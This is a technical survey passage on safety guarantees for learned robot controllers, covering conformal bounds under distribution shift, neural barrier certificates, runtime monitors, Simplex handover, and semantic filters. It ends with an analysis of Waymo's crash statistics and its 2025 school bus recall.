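The terms with $r$ offset the worst effect of a model error of size $r$. If the error stays within $r$ for the whole run, the original conditions hold on the real machine, so by the barrier theorem it stays in the safe set. This happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for runs of the calibrated length, if the controller and the distribution of starting states are the same as in the calibration runs.

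The Lyapunov version also has a problem near the goal. For a robot on a line with $\hat{f} = u$, the condition requires the robot to move towards the goal faster than $r$ from either side, however close it is. The command would have to jump at the goal, but the theorem assumes a continuous controller. With a continuous command, engineers can expect the robot to converge only to a neighbourhood of the goal.

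*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies conformal bounds to a controller that plans in a compressed description that a network computes from its input data. The planner must also keep the predicted states inside a region that contains most of the calibration data, so that the robot avoids situations for which there is no data. According to the paper, the guarantee still assumes that errors in operation are exchangeable with those in calibration.

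### Tail risk without an assumed distribution

An ordinary conformal bound limits how often an error is too large, but not by how much. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) bounds the tail cost instead. Spectral risk measures, which include CVaR, are weighted averages of outcomes that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones.

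Let the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ be the prediction error in calibration run $i$ minus a buffer $\lambda$. The method takes the smallest buffer for which

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \theta,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of run $i$, $w_{\max}$ the largest possible weight, $B$ the largest possible loss and $\theta$ the risk limit. For a CVaR over the worst 10%, runs in the worst tenth have weight 10 and the others have weight zero. The terms with $w_{\max}$ add one imaginary run with the worst possible result, to allow for the run that has not happened yet. With 1,000 calibration runs and a largest loss of 5 metres, the imaginary run widens the buffer by about 5 centimetres.

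The method doesn't assume a distribution, but it needs a known maximum loss. The theorem also uses the true ranking of losses, which the experiments estimate from a separate set of runs.

Eom and Ersal simulated a vehicle avoiding an obstacle that moves towards it, and shifted the predicted obstacle position by half a metre in both directions. A controller that calculated CVaR from these biased forecasts broke its risk limit in 52.9% of 1,000 runs and avoided the obstacle in 67.5%. With the conformal buffer, the controller broke the limit in 6.0% of runs and avoided the obstacle in 100%, and each decision took 50 milliseconds instead of 105. Some violations remained because the guarantee averages over all obstacle paths, while the test measured the risk of each path separately.

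The comparison favours the new method because it could estimate the size of the bias from 1,000 recorded errors, while the other method had no such data. The results show how much calibration helps when a forecast is wrong, but not that a spectral buffer works better than an ordinary conformal one.

### How a controller changes its own data

The main objection to all these bounds is that the next run may not resemble the recorded ones. This *distribution shift* can come from the environment, for example when a robot moves to a busier district or the days get shorter. It can also come from the controller, because engineers calibrate a margin with one controller and then build it into a new one, which issues different commands and sends the machine to different states.

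Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which this makes a safe machine unsafe. The model predicts $\dot{x} = u$, but the real machine follows $\dot{x} = -(1+x)u$, so it moves in the opposite direction. The safe set is $x \ge 0$, and runs start between 0 and 1. During calibration the controller always issues $u = -0.3$, which moves the real machine away from the boundary, so every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model error is 1.34.

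With this margin and $\kappa = 0.5$, the filter requires a command of at least $1.34 - 0.5x$. In the model, such a command pushes the machine away from the boundary, but in reality it drives the machine across it within a second from every starting state. The bound was correct for the small commands in the calibration runs, but these commands are larger and always cause errors above 1.34.

On a street, the shift can also come from other people reacting to the car. Pedestrians step out in front of a car that approaches a crossing slowly. If its engineers change the controller so that the car arrives faster, some pedestrians will wait instead, and forecasts calibrated on their earlier behaviour will no longer fit. Recalibrating with the new controller produces a new margin, which changes the controller again. Binny and Dixit call this *endogenous* distribution shift.

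*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the bound during operation, widening it after misses and narrowing it otherwise. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object in *When Environments Shift* that this controls only the average miss rate over time, so all the misses could happen at one busy junction. In *CoCoNav* (2026), a study of navigation through crowds, the adaptive bound repeatedly grew to infinity after a shift. Two methods that keep the bound finite reached the goal in every test with eight pedestrians.

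### Allowing for the reaction in advance

The method that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues published in 2025 enlarges the margin before each change of controller. Let $r$ be the present radius of the tube and $q$ the conformal bound from new runs with the present controller. The next radius $r'$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$r' \ge q + g\,|r' - r|.$$

The gain $g$ bounds how much the prediction error can grow per metre of change in the radius. If the current radius is 2 metres, the new runs support a radius of 1 metre, and $g$ is 0.3, then the next radius is 1.23 metres. Engineers then collect new runs and repeat the calculation.

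Each new controller meets its safety target with high confidence if the pedestrian's reaction is at most proportional to the change in the car's plan, the plan changes smoothly with the radius, and the starting radius is already safe. The published convergence result also requires $g$ to be below one third.

In a simulation with a pedestrian who moves away from the car, the target was 90% coverage, meaning that the tube should contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. Each update used 1,000 runs. The robust method kept coverage at or above the target while the radius shrank. With a tube calibrated only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. With repeated calibration but no allowance for reactions, coverage also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the radius settled.

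A second simulation placed a quadcopter among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre with coverage above 90%, although the $g$ of 0.6 was outside the range of the convergence result. Every method, including the simple ones, avoided all collisions because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about safety among people who react strongly.

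Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' 2026 paper applies the same update to model errors. In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles and a 90% target, the model error stayed within its bound in 66.8% of runs when the bound was calibrated once, 87.2% with simple recalibration, and 99.8% with the robust update. All three controllers avoided every obstacle, so exceeding the bound removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a collision. The 99.8% result suggests that the robust margin was wider than necessary.

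The weak point is $g$, whose theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of the run, so engineers may have to estimate it from data. No one can derive it for pedestrians from first principles. The smoothness assumption also fails when a slightly larger radius abruptly switches the car's plan from passing in front of a pedestrian to passing behind. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance for groups of robots that update their margins together.

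### Generating data for a new environment

Rahaman and colleagues address distribution shifts caused by changes in the environment. They assume that a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density, indicates which environment it is in. A diffusion model learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity and generates synthetic calibration data for the current conditions. The method then adds a correction for the difference between the synthetic and real errors. The guarantee requires an upper bound on that difference. They estimate this bound from real data collected in the same environment or in similar ones.

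They tested the method in ten simulated environments in which two moving obstacles headed for different destinations, and trained the diffusion model on only five of these environments. The observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. With a 90% coverage target, both versions with the correction kept their coverage in all ten environments and were almost perfectly safe. Without the correction, using only synthetic data led to some collisions. Using calibration data from the original environment led to frequent collisions when the robot followed its first plan to the end. Replanning at every step prevented many of these, although coverage remained poor.

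Rahaman and colleagues report that a decision takes less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. The simulated vehicle makes a decision every eighth of a second, so a real vehicle might need a faster version of the method. The method also leaves out obstacles that react to the robot, which the group plans to study next.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit recalibrate the margin after every change of controller and move only part of the way to the new value, repeating this until the margin stops changing. They prove that the process converges if a change in people's behaviour produces a smaller change in the margin, which then produces a still smaller change in behaviour. The guarantee covers the final controller but not the runs made before reaching it.

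In the simulations, vehicles tried to cross each other's paths. With two vehicles, only one used conformal margins, and the allowed miss probability for each prediction region was 15%. With three vehicles, all of them used conformal margins, and the limit was 10%. The table also includes a version that retrains the predictor in every round.

| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Missed predictions | Success | Collisions, three vehicles | Missed predictions | Success |
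|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating only once made the vehicle too cautious in the first setting, where it sometimes deadlocked, and overconfident in the second. Engineers therefore can't assume that an outdated margin errs on the safe side. Recalibration without retraining slightly exceeded the 10% limit with three vehicles. Its margins also began to change again when the process ran longer, so the convergence condition evidently didn't hold there.

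The table also makes the results look better than they would by the theorem's measure, because it gives the percentage of individual predictions that miss, while the theorem concerns the worst error in a whole run. If 7.1% of predictions miss, the share of runs with at least one miss may well be above 10%.

### Sampled bounds and proofs

A sampled bound covers whatever affected the recorded runs, whether or not anyone modelled it. If a worn tyre, a software delay or a rounding error made the robot stray, the scores include the effect. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so 19 runs give a 95% bound for a pendulum or for a vehicle with a million-parameter controller. By contrast, formal verifiers in the studies described earlier handled at most eight state variables with a learned controller.

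A proof covers every state in its region, including untested ones, and every disturbance within its bound. It has no failure probability that adds up over a million trips. If pedestrians start to behave differently but stay below the assumed top speed, the proof still holds, whereas a conformal bound may not. Sampling alone also can't practically establish very small failure rates, because doing so takes too many runs without a failure.

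Engineers can use samples to test an assumption of a proof. The braking robot's guarantee, for example, assumes that the brakes deliver at least 4 metres per second per second. Suppose the brakes reach that figure in all 300 independent test stops on the sidewalks where the robot will work. The engineers can then be 95% confident that the brakes fall short in at most about 1% of such stops, and so that the robot touches the wall in at most about 1% of them if the gap is measured correctly. When wet leaves cover the sidewalks in autumn, the theorem still holds, but the engineers have to repeat the 300 stops to check its assumption under the new conditions.

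## What simulation and robot experiments show

An experiment tests the controller, certificate and sensors together, along with the assumptions that connect them. If a verifier has checked the certificate over a region and the robot still crashes inside it, one of the assumptions must be wrong. If engineers have only trained the certificate, a crash may mean that training missed a state, and a run without a crash is little evidence about states the robot didn't visit.

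Most tests of controllers with verified certificates have been in simulation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* proves contraction over a whole region for a drone model with ten state variables, two more than in the largest controller proofs described earlier. The simulated drone started from ten random states in that region and followed several reference paths. The simulator used the same kind of model as the proof, so these runs test the software more than the model. The hardware experiments below used certificates that engineers had derived by hand or trained, and no computer had checked the trained ones over a region.

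### Three well-known cases

The survey by Dawson and colleagues opens with three successes: a drone flying through turbulence from propeller wash, a robot walking with uncertain parameters, and "provably safe" control of more than 1,000 agents. All three were simulations, and none of the certificates had a computer-checked proof.

Sun and colleagues tested their learned controller on a drone model with six state variables, flying close to the ground, where the air that the propellers push down changes the lift. They modeled this effect with a four-layer neural network fitted to data from a real drone. At the 95th percentile, the learned controller had an accumulated tracking error of 0.59 relative to its starting error, compared with 0.71 for a model predictive controller and 0.79 for reinforcement learning. The learned controller computed each command in 0.36 milliseconds. The predictive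 controller, which came from a general-purpose software library, took 3.4 seconds, far too long to fly a real drone.

*Neural Lander* (2018) tested a different design earlier, in real flights near the ground. A network learns the aerodynamic forces and a conventional controller compensates for them, with a theoretical proof of stability. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) lists the experiments as following a path near the ground, landing at set points, and crossing a table, which suddenly reduces the drone's height above the surface below. The drone followed its path better along all three axes than it did with a baseline controller. *Neural Lander* argues that its stability guarantee implies generalisation to unseen conditions, but it leaves unseen disturbances, such as wind from an array of fans, to future work.

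The walking result shows the effect of a wrong model most clearly. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) simulates RABBIT, a two-legged robot that has to land each step within a 5-centimetre range on a stepping stone. The filter's model had half the robot's true mass and inertia. With this filter, the robot first broke the step-length limits after 5.6 steps on average, in ten runs of up to 20 steps.

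They then trained a network to estimate the model's error where it matters to the filter, in the rates of change of the certificates. For the Lyapunov function, the corrected estimate is

$$\dot{V} \approx \dot{V}_{\text{model}} + a(x) + b(x)u,$$

where the network supplies $a$ and $b$. The barrier and friction conditions get similar corrections. Every condition stays linear in the command $u$, so the filter is still a quadratic program. With these corrections, the robot completed a 20-step run without missing a stone or exceeding its friction limit.

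The correction worked in only some of the conditions it was not trained on. With its original mass and a weight on its torso, the robot stayed within its limits on the stones for weights from 43 to 72 kilograms, or 134% to 225% of its own mass. Lighter weights fall outside that range even though they are closer to the original model, presumably because a network trained on a robot twice as heavy overcorrects for one that is only slightly heavier. Training also requires the robot to stay up long enough to provide data. When the true mass was 70% of the modelled mass, the uncorrected controller failed after one step, but training still succeeded. At 50%, the controller failed after 0.06 seconds and training did not succeed.

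*Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) tested barrier functions on a physical two-legged robot, which it describes as the first experimental demonstration of this kind. It also uses learning to reduce the model's error, arguing that no model of a real walking robot is accurate enough for the safety conditions to hold without correction.

### A thousand simulated drones

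In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give every drone the same controller and barrier function, which depend only on the states of that drone and its neighbours. If every drone starts in its safe set and satisfies the barrier condition at all times, no two collide. This theorem holds for any number of drones, so the researchers could train with eight and test with 1,024.

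But training enforces the condition only at sampled states, so during the test the program checks each proposed command. If the condition fails, the program adjusts the command by gradient descent to reduce the violation. The paper measures safety as the share of time a drone spends outside the danger distance, averaged over all drones. The last two columns below show the average share of time spent within that distance, multiplied by the number of drones.

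| Drones in the maze | Safe time, network alone | Safe time, with correction | Average number in danger, network alone | Average number in danger, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 32 | 98.69% | 99.87% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 97.41% | 99.56% | 27 | 4.5 |

A safety rate of 99.56% thus means that four or five drones were too close to something at any given moment. Qin and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee complete safety, so the survey's description of it as "provably safe" is too strong. In their tests, the method still kept drones and ground robots safer than the learning and planning methods they compared it with. A run with 32 drones took about 200 seconds, whereas they estimate that an earlier method with a hand-made barrier function would take over 70 hours.

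Later work used more realistic drones. In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), each simulated drone has 12 state variables, and the safety rate fell from 100% with 16 drones to 99.3% with 128. *GCBF+* (2024) flew a swarm of Crazyflies, palm-sized research drones, in four sets of experiments. The learned controller chose a target acceleration for each drone every 50 milliseconds, and a conventional controller carried it out. Training had treated each drone as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded, so the flights tested that simplification on real drones. They did not test whether the drones could estimate positions from their own sensors, because a motion-capture system in the room supplied the positions.

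### A robot in unfamiliar rooms

A barrier function that depends on the robot's position encodes where the obstacles were during training. *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) uses one that depends on the lidar scan instead. For each possible command, the robot predicts its next scan by shifting and rotating the current one, and rejects any command whose predicted scan violates the barrier condition.

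Their controller also addresses deadlock. At every step, it normally chooses a command that lowers a Lyapunov function of the distance and direction to the goal. When no safe command does this, the robot wanders at random around the obstacle, keeping the barrier value roughly constant, until the Lyapunov function is lower than it was when the robot got stuck. If the certificates are valid, the robot eventually reaches any goal that has a safe path to it, though the proof doesn't bound how long this takes.

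After training in one simulated room with eight obstacles, the controller ran in 500 random rooms. It never collided, and it reached the goal within ten seconds in 93.2% of them. A model predictive controller avoided collisions in 99.6% of the rooms (all but two) and reached the goal in 90.4%, but it took 102 milliseconds per command, compared with 18 for the learned controller. The difference of two collisions is too small to show which controller is safer. Having no collisions in 500 runs implies, at 95% confidence, that the learned controller's collision rate is at most about 0.6% in rooms drawn the same way. Two other learned controllers, one that used positions instead of scans and one trained by reinforcement learning, had lower safety rates.

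The group checked the barrier condition at 100,000 sampled states and found a suitable command at each, but they acknowledge that this is not a proof. On a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, the controller escaped from a dead end and avoided an obstacle that someone threw into its path. The robot's standard mapping and planning software got stuck when the obstacle appeared and had to rotate the robot to rebuild its map. The group reported no failure rate for this demonstration.

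### Humanoids and filters during training

A safety filter can protect a robot while it learns, as in the cart-pole example from Schoellig and colleagues. But a network that always trains behind a filter may come to depend on it, because it is never trained on the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposes.

*CBF-RL* (2025) filters the network's commands during training and also rewards it for proposing safe ones. The trained humanoid then climbs stairs without a filter. The safety theorem covers only commands that satisfy the barrier condition, and without the filter nothing guarantees that they do, so the evidence for safety on the stairs is the robot's record in trials. Engineers who want the theorem to apply can leave the filter on, and a network trained this way should seldom trigger it.

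Other humanoid projects keep the filter during operation. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests one on TOCABI, a robot with 33 joints. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot's motion, and the tests check whether the full robot stays safe when that model is wrong. On the real robot, the tasks include keeping both hands inside a boundary during tai chi movements, balancing on one leg, and avoiding obstacles while a person controls it remotely.

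How the filter learns where the obstacles are varies a great deal. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares its own system with several recent ones:

| System | Robot | Source of the obstacle positions | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-SSA | G1 | An Apple Vision Pro headset, not the robot's sensors | Filters remote control by a person |
| ConstrainedMimic | G1 | Assumed in advance | Constrains a trained movement policy |
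| ARMOR | GR1 | Distance sensors on the arms | Trains a policy to avoid collisions |
| RECAL | Digit V3 | Depth measurements from the robot's viewpoint | Adapts whole-body commands |
| Electrical switching | Humanoid | Colour and depth camera on the robot | Filters remote control by a person |

ConstrainedMimic leaves onboard perception to future work. A successful run with assumed or externally sensed obstacles can support a claim about the filter, but not about a robot that has to detect the obstacles itself.

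### What happens when an assumption fails

Few experiments test what happens when a single assumption fails. Model error has been studied most, and RABBIT's missed stepping stones show that a filter with a valid safety proof can fail within seconds if its model has the wrong mass. Engineers can learn a correction, as in that study, or design for a bounded error and accept a wider safety margin, as with TOCABI's filter. Only the second approach comes with a guarantee that holds for any error within a given bound.

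The evidence on delay is more limited. The TurtleBot's controller ran ten times a second but received only five scans a second, so every other command used an old scan. The robot tolerated this, but it was moving slowly. At half a metre per second, a scan that is a tenth of a second old misplaces a fixed obstacle by 5 centimetres, and at 9 metres per second by 90 centimetres. RABBIT's simulated motors took about 4 milliseconds to respond to a change in command. Training had not included this lag, but the corrected controller tolerated it. According to the survey by Dawson and colleagues, as of 2022 nobody had yet allowed for communication delay in learned certificates.

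When the motors saturate, the filter's quadratic program may have no solution. One remedy is to solve a relaxed program during training and penalise the certificate network wherever a solution requires the relaxation. The network then learns a certificate that the available force can usually satisfy. RABBIT had a torque limit of 200 newton metres in both training and testing, so its results don't show what would happen if a worn motor delivered less torque than expected.

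If engineers know a bound on the error in the state estimate, they can tighten the barrier condition to allow for it, but the survey found no published method for learning a barrier that meets the tighter condition. The TurtleBot reached the goal even though it estimated its position relative to the goal from the motion of its wheels and received some false lidar readings. Missing readings are more dangerous than false ones. The theory assumes that no obstacle has parts thin enough to fit between neighbouring beams. The TurtleBot used 32 beams, which are about 39 centimetres apart at two metres, so it could easily miss a chair leg until it was close.

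Cameras are harder still because each new image depends on lighting, texture and whatever was hidden before, whereas a program can predict the next lidar scan by geometry. Researchers have trained generative models to predict images, but according to the survey, how those models' errors affect safety remains poorly understood. Most systems therefore convert the image into positions and apply the filter to those. The proof assumes that the positions are correct to within a known error.

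### Checking the certificate along the robot's path

If a certificate is too large to verify in advance, the robot can check it during operation. The simplest monitor computes how fast the certificate's value is changing and triggers a fail-safe mode when the rate breaks the required condition. This needs almost no computing power, but it warns only after the condition has failed, when it may be too late to stop.

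Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, look ahead instead. Their monitor repeats three steps:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach within a short horizon.
3. It runs a verifier on that region. If the certificate's conditions fail anywhere in it, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger the fail-safe.

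The monitor has to allow for the robot's movement while the verifier runs. Suppose it observes the robot every $\varepsilon$ seconds, finishes each check within that time, and has to warn $h$ seconds in advance. Each check must then cover the $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds after the observation. For a robot that takes one second to stop and is checked ten times a second, that is 1.2 seconds. If a check fails, the previous one still covers the next full second. The theorem guarantees that a positive verdict is correct for this horizon, provided the computed region contains the robot's future states.

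Henzinger and colleagues argue that this takes exponentially less computation than checking the whole state space. With eight state variables and 100 grid points along each axis, the whole space has $10^{16}$ points, while a single path contains only about 100. But nobody knows the future path exactly, so the monitor has to check a region with some width in every direction. If that region is a tenth as wide as the whole space along each axis, it contains $10^8$ points. That is far fewer than $10^{16}$, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

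The monitor does not need access to the controller, so it suits software from another supplier, but it can be very cautious. Suppose the braking robot is moving at 4 metres per second and the monitor has to allow for full acceleration during the next 1.2 seconds. In that time the robot could cover 7.7 metres and reach 8.8 metres per second, and it would then need another 9.7 metres to stop. The monitor would therefore warn whenever the wall was closer than about 17 metres, although a filter that controls the brakes does not have to act until the wall is 2.84 metres away. Even a rough prediction of what the controller will do would shorten the monitor's warning distance considerably.

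In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected both unsafe behaviour and faults in the certificate, with little computing overhead. The theorem covers only the time up to the warning, so showing that the fail-safe can then bring the machine to safety requires a separate proof.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* architecture builds a system around that second proof. A learned controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the state and transfers control to a simple, verified controller when the learned one is about to break the safety conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the two controllers need not have the same abilities. A delivery robot's verified controller may only be able to brake in a straight line, which is enough if someone can prove that braking is safe wherever the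 switch happens.

Simplex decides when to switch controllers by predicting which states the machine could reach next. *Real-time reachability* computes an outer bound on those states within the time available, and the trusted controller takes over while it can still recover. Unlike a filter that makes the smallest possible change to each command, Simplex replaces the learned controller completely. The proof covers the trusted controller, the monitor and the switch, so it holds regardless of the learned controller's size.

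Simplex works best for machines that can easily reach a safe state. A wheeled robot can usually stop. But a drone has to keep flying until it lands, and a humanoid balancing on one leg would fall if its motors held still, so the trusted controller may have to solve a difficult problem itself. The two controllers can also share a weakness. If both rely on the same camera and the camera fails to detect a glass door, the monitor will not trigger a switch.

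### The gap in scale

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. The sizes of the networks verified so far support this. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues knew of no effective way to verify certificates with more than about 100 neurons. In the studies described earlier, the largest network controller with a verified certificate was the robot arm's, with 256 neurons and roughly 13,000 parameters.

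Verifying a learned certificate can take hours, even for small machines. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), verifying that the certificates decrease takes less than a second for a pendulum and five to eight minutes on a graphics processor for a planar drone. For a SCARA industrial arm, it takes five to ten hours, or more than 12 on an ordinary processor.

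*Vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, have billions of parameters. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about seven billion, some 500,000 times as many as the verified arm controller. The number of inputs is at least as serious an obstacle as the number of parameters. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the largest region proofs here cover ten state variables. The humanoid TOCABI falls between the two, with 78 state variables, counting the angle and speed of each of its 33 joints and the position, orientation and motion of its body.

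Faster verifiers alone will not close this gap, because a proof about a closed loop also needs a model of how the machine's inputs change, and nobody has a complete and accurate one for a camera in a kitchen. Filters, monitors and trusted backup controllers avoid this problem because their proofs hold for any action the large model outputs. These proofs can establish that an arm stays out of a marked region, but not that it picks up the right object.

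### Do not carry a full cup over a laptop

People expect a household robot to avoid more than collisions. For example, it should not carry a full cup over a laptop, even if it would not hit anything. *Semantic* safety filters try to enforce such everyday rules by translating them into regions and limits that a barrier function can use.

Formal logic offers a precise way to write the rule down. With $\Box$ for "at all times", it becomes

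$$\Box\bigl((\text{carrying the cup} \wedge \text{cup is full}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{above the laptop}\bigr).$$

Small errors in a formula can change its meaning. Manganaris and colleagues omit the outer brackets from a rule meant to keep a robot out of an occupied conference room. By the usual conventions, the printed formula restricts the robot only if the room stays occupied forever.

The filter also needs a number to control. Let $d$ be the horizontal distance from the cup to the nearest edge of the laptop, and suppose the designer wants at least 10 centimetres. For an arm moving towards the laptop at speed $v$ with a braking rate $a$, the braking robot's barrier function needs only this extra distance:

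$$h = d - 0.1 - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The arm needs about 6 centimetres to stop from half a metre per second if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It therefore has to be braking fully by the time the cup is 16 centimetres from the laptop. A second barrier could limit how far the arm tilts the cup.

Researchers have built filters of this kind for robot arms. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Selvaggio and colleagues enforce semantic rules with barrier functions on a map made in advance, while the VLPSA system constructs its safety functions during operation. A map made in advance can be checked more carefully, but it becomes wrong as soon as someone moves a mapped object.

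Some tasks also require exceptions. A filter that keeps the robot away from every object would stop it from picking anything up, so VLPSA removes the target objects and their destinations from its map of occupied space. The electrical-switching robot likewise exempts the target its operator selects. If the software exempts the wrong object, the filter offers no protection where the robot is about to make contact.

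The barrier theorem guarantees that the estimated position of the cup stays out of the marked region if the arm follows its commands and the limits are achievable. It can't establish that the dark rectangle on the table is a laptop, that the cup is full, that 10 centimetres is enough if someone bumps the arm, or that the list of rules is complete. A table with 20 objects has 380 ordered pairs of the form "this above that". If a language model judged each pair correctly 99% of the time, it would still make nearly four mistakes per table on average, some of them needless restrictions and others missing rules.

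Engineers can measure these errors by testing the recognition software separately, just as they would test the brakes of the braking robot. The filter's proof applies to the scenes where the software marked the right region.

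## What vehicles in service show, and what regulators ask for

Researchers choose the situations they test, but a driverless taxi has to handle whatever happens on the road. Its crash record reflects the combined performance of perception, planning, control and the remote staff who advise the car when its software's confidence is low. A low crash rate is therefore good evidence that the service as a whole is safe, but it doesn't show which component is responsible.

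### Crash rates over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's researchers compare the number of crashes the fleet has had, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

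| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the published rates and percentages. The intervals are exact limits for Waymo's counts under a Poisson model, the standard model for rare events. They leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, which is small because the benchmark is based on billions of miles.

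The benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of mileage, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. The researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. For the "any injury" outcomes, they also correct for the human injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which are 32% of the total according to a federal estimate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

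San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes. Its benchmark rate is 0.39 per million miles, about four times Phoenix's. The reduction in injury crashes also varies between cities, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so the combined figure doesn't predict the result in a new city.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but it takes its crash counts from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It also publishes the data, so others can repeat the calculation, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. But some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to the transport journalist Hawkins.

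One objection to comparing Waymo with average human drivers is that they include drunk drivers and people in old cars. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of the general population and 90% below those of people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober drivers alone, because no public data show how many miles they drive.

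The fleet's airbag crashes fell by the same percentage as its injury crashes. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, which suggests that injury crashes didn't fall simply because some taxis had no occupants to injure. Time of day is harder to adjust for, because crash rates are higher late at night but the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark could therefore be too high or too low, depending on when the taxis drive.

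The serious-injury count is small and may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, some of which arrive late. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%. None of these objections seems large enough to explain the whole difference, so there is strong evidence that the service injures fewer people per mile than average drivers on the same streets.

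### What the mileage can establish about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Suppose that human drivers on the same streets are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, with a 7% chance of having none. So even having no fatal crashes would not quite be enough to show with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer.

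If the fleet's true rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would need to drive about 800 million miles to have a 90% chance of demonstrating an improvement. According to NHTSA, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At the average pace since then, it would reach 800 million in about three more years, or sooner if the fleet grows. The software will change many times before then, so the result would be an average over many versions.

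The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, though deaths might not fall as much if the few remaining crashes were unusually severe. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful supporting evidence, but they depend on how realistically the simulator reproduces the crashes.

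### The school buses

Crash statistics don't include incidents in which a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car crossed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and then passed the stop arm on the other side.

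Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December 2025. Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

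The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers.

Scene recognition seems to have worked in these cases, since the cars slowed or stopped for the bus. The forecast was wrong, and the software then ranked the rule against blocking a bus above the rule to wait for it. A stability certificate would not have caught this, because it covers how well a car follows its path, not whether the path is legal. A barrier function that only prevents collisions would not have intervened either, since the cars hit nobody.

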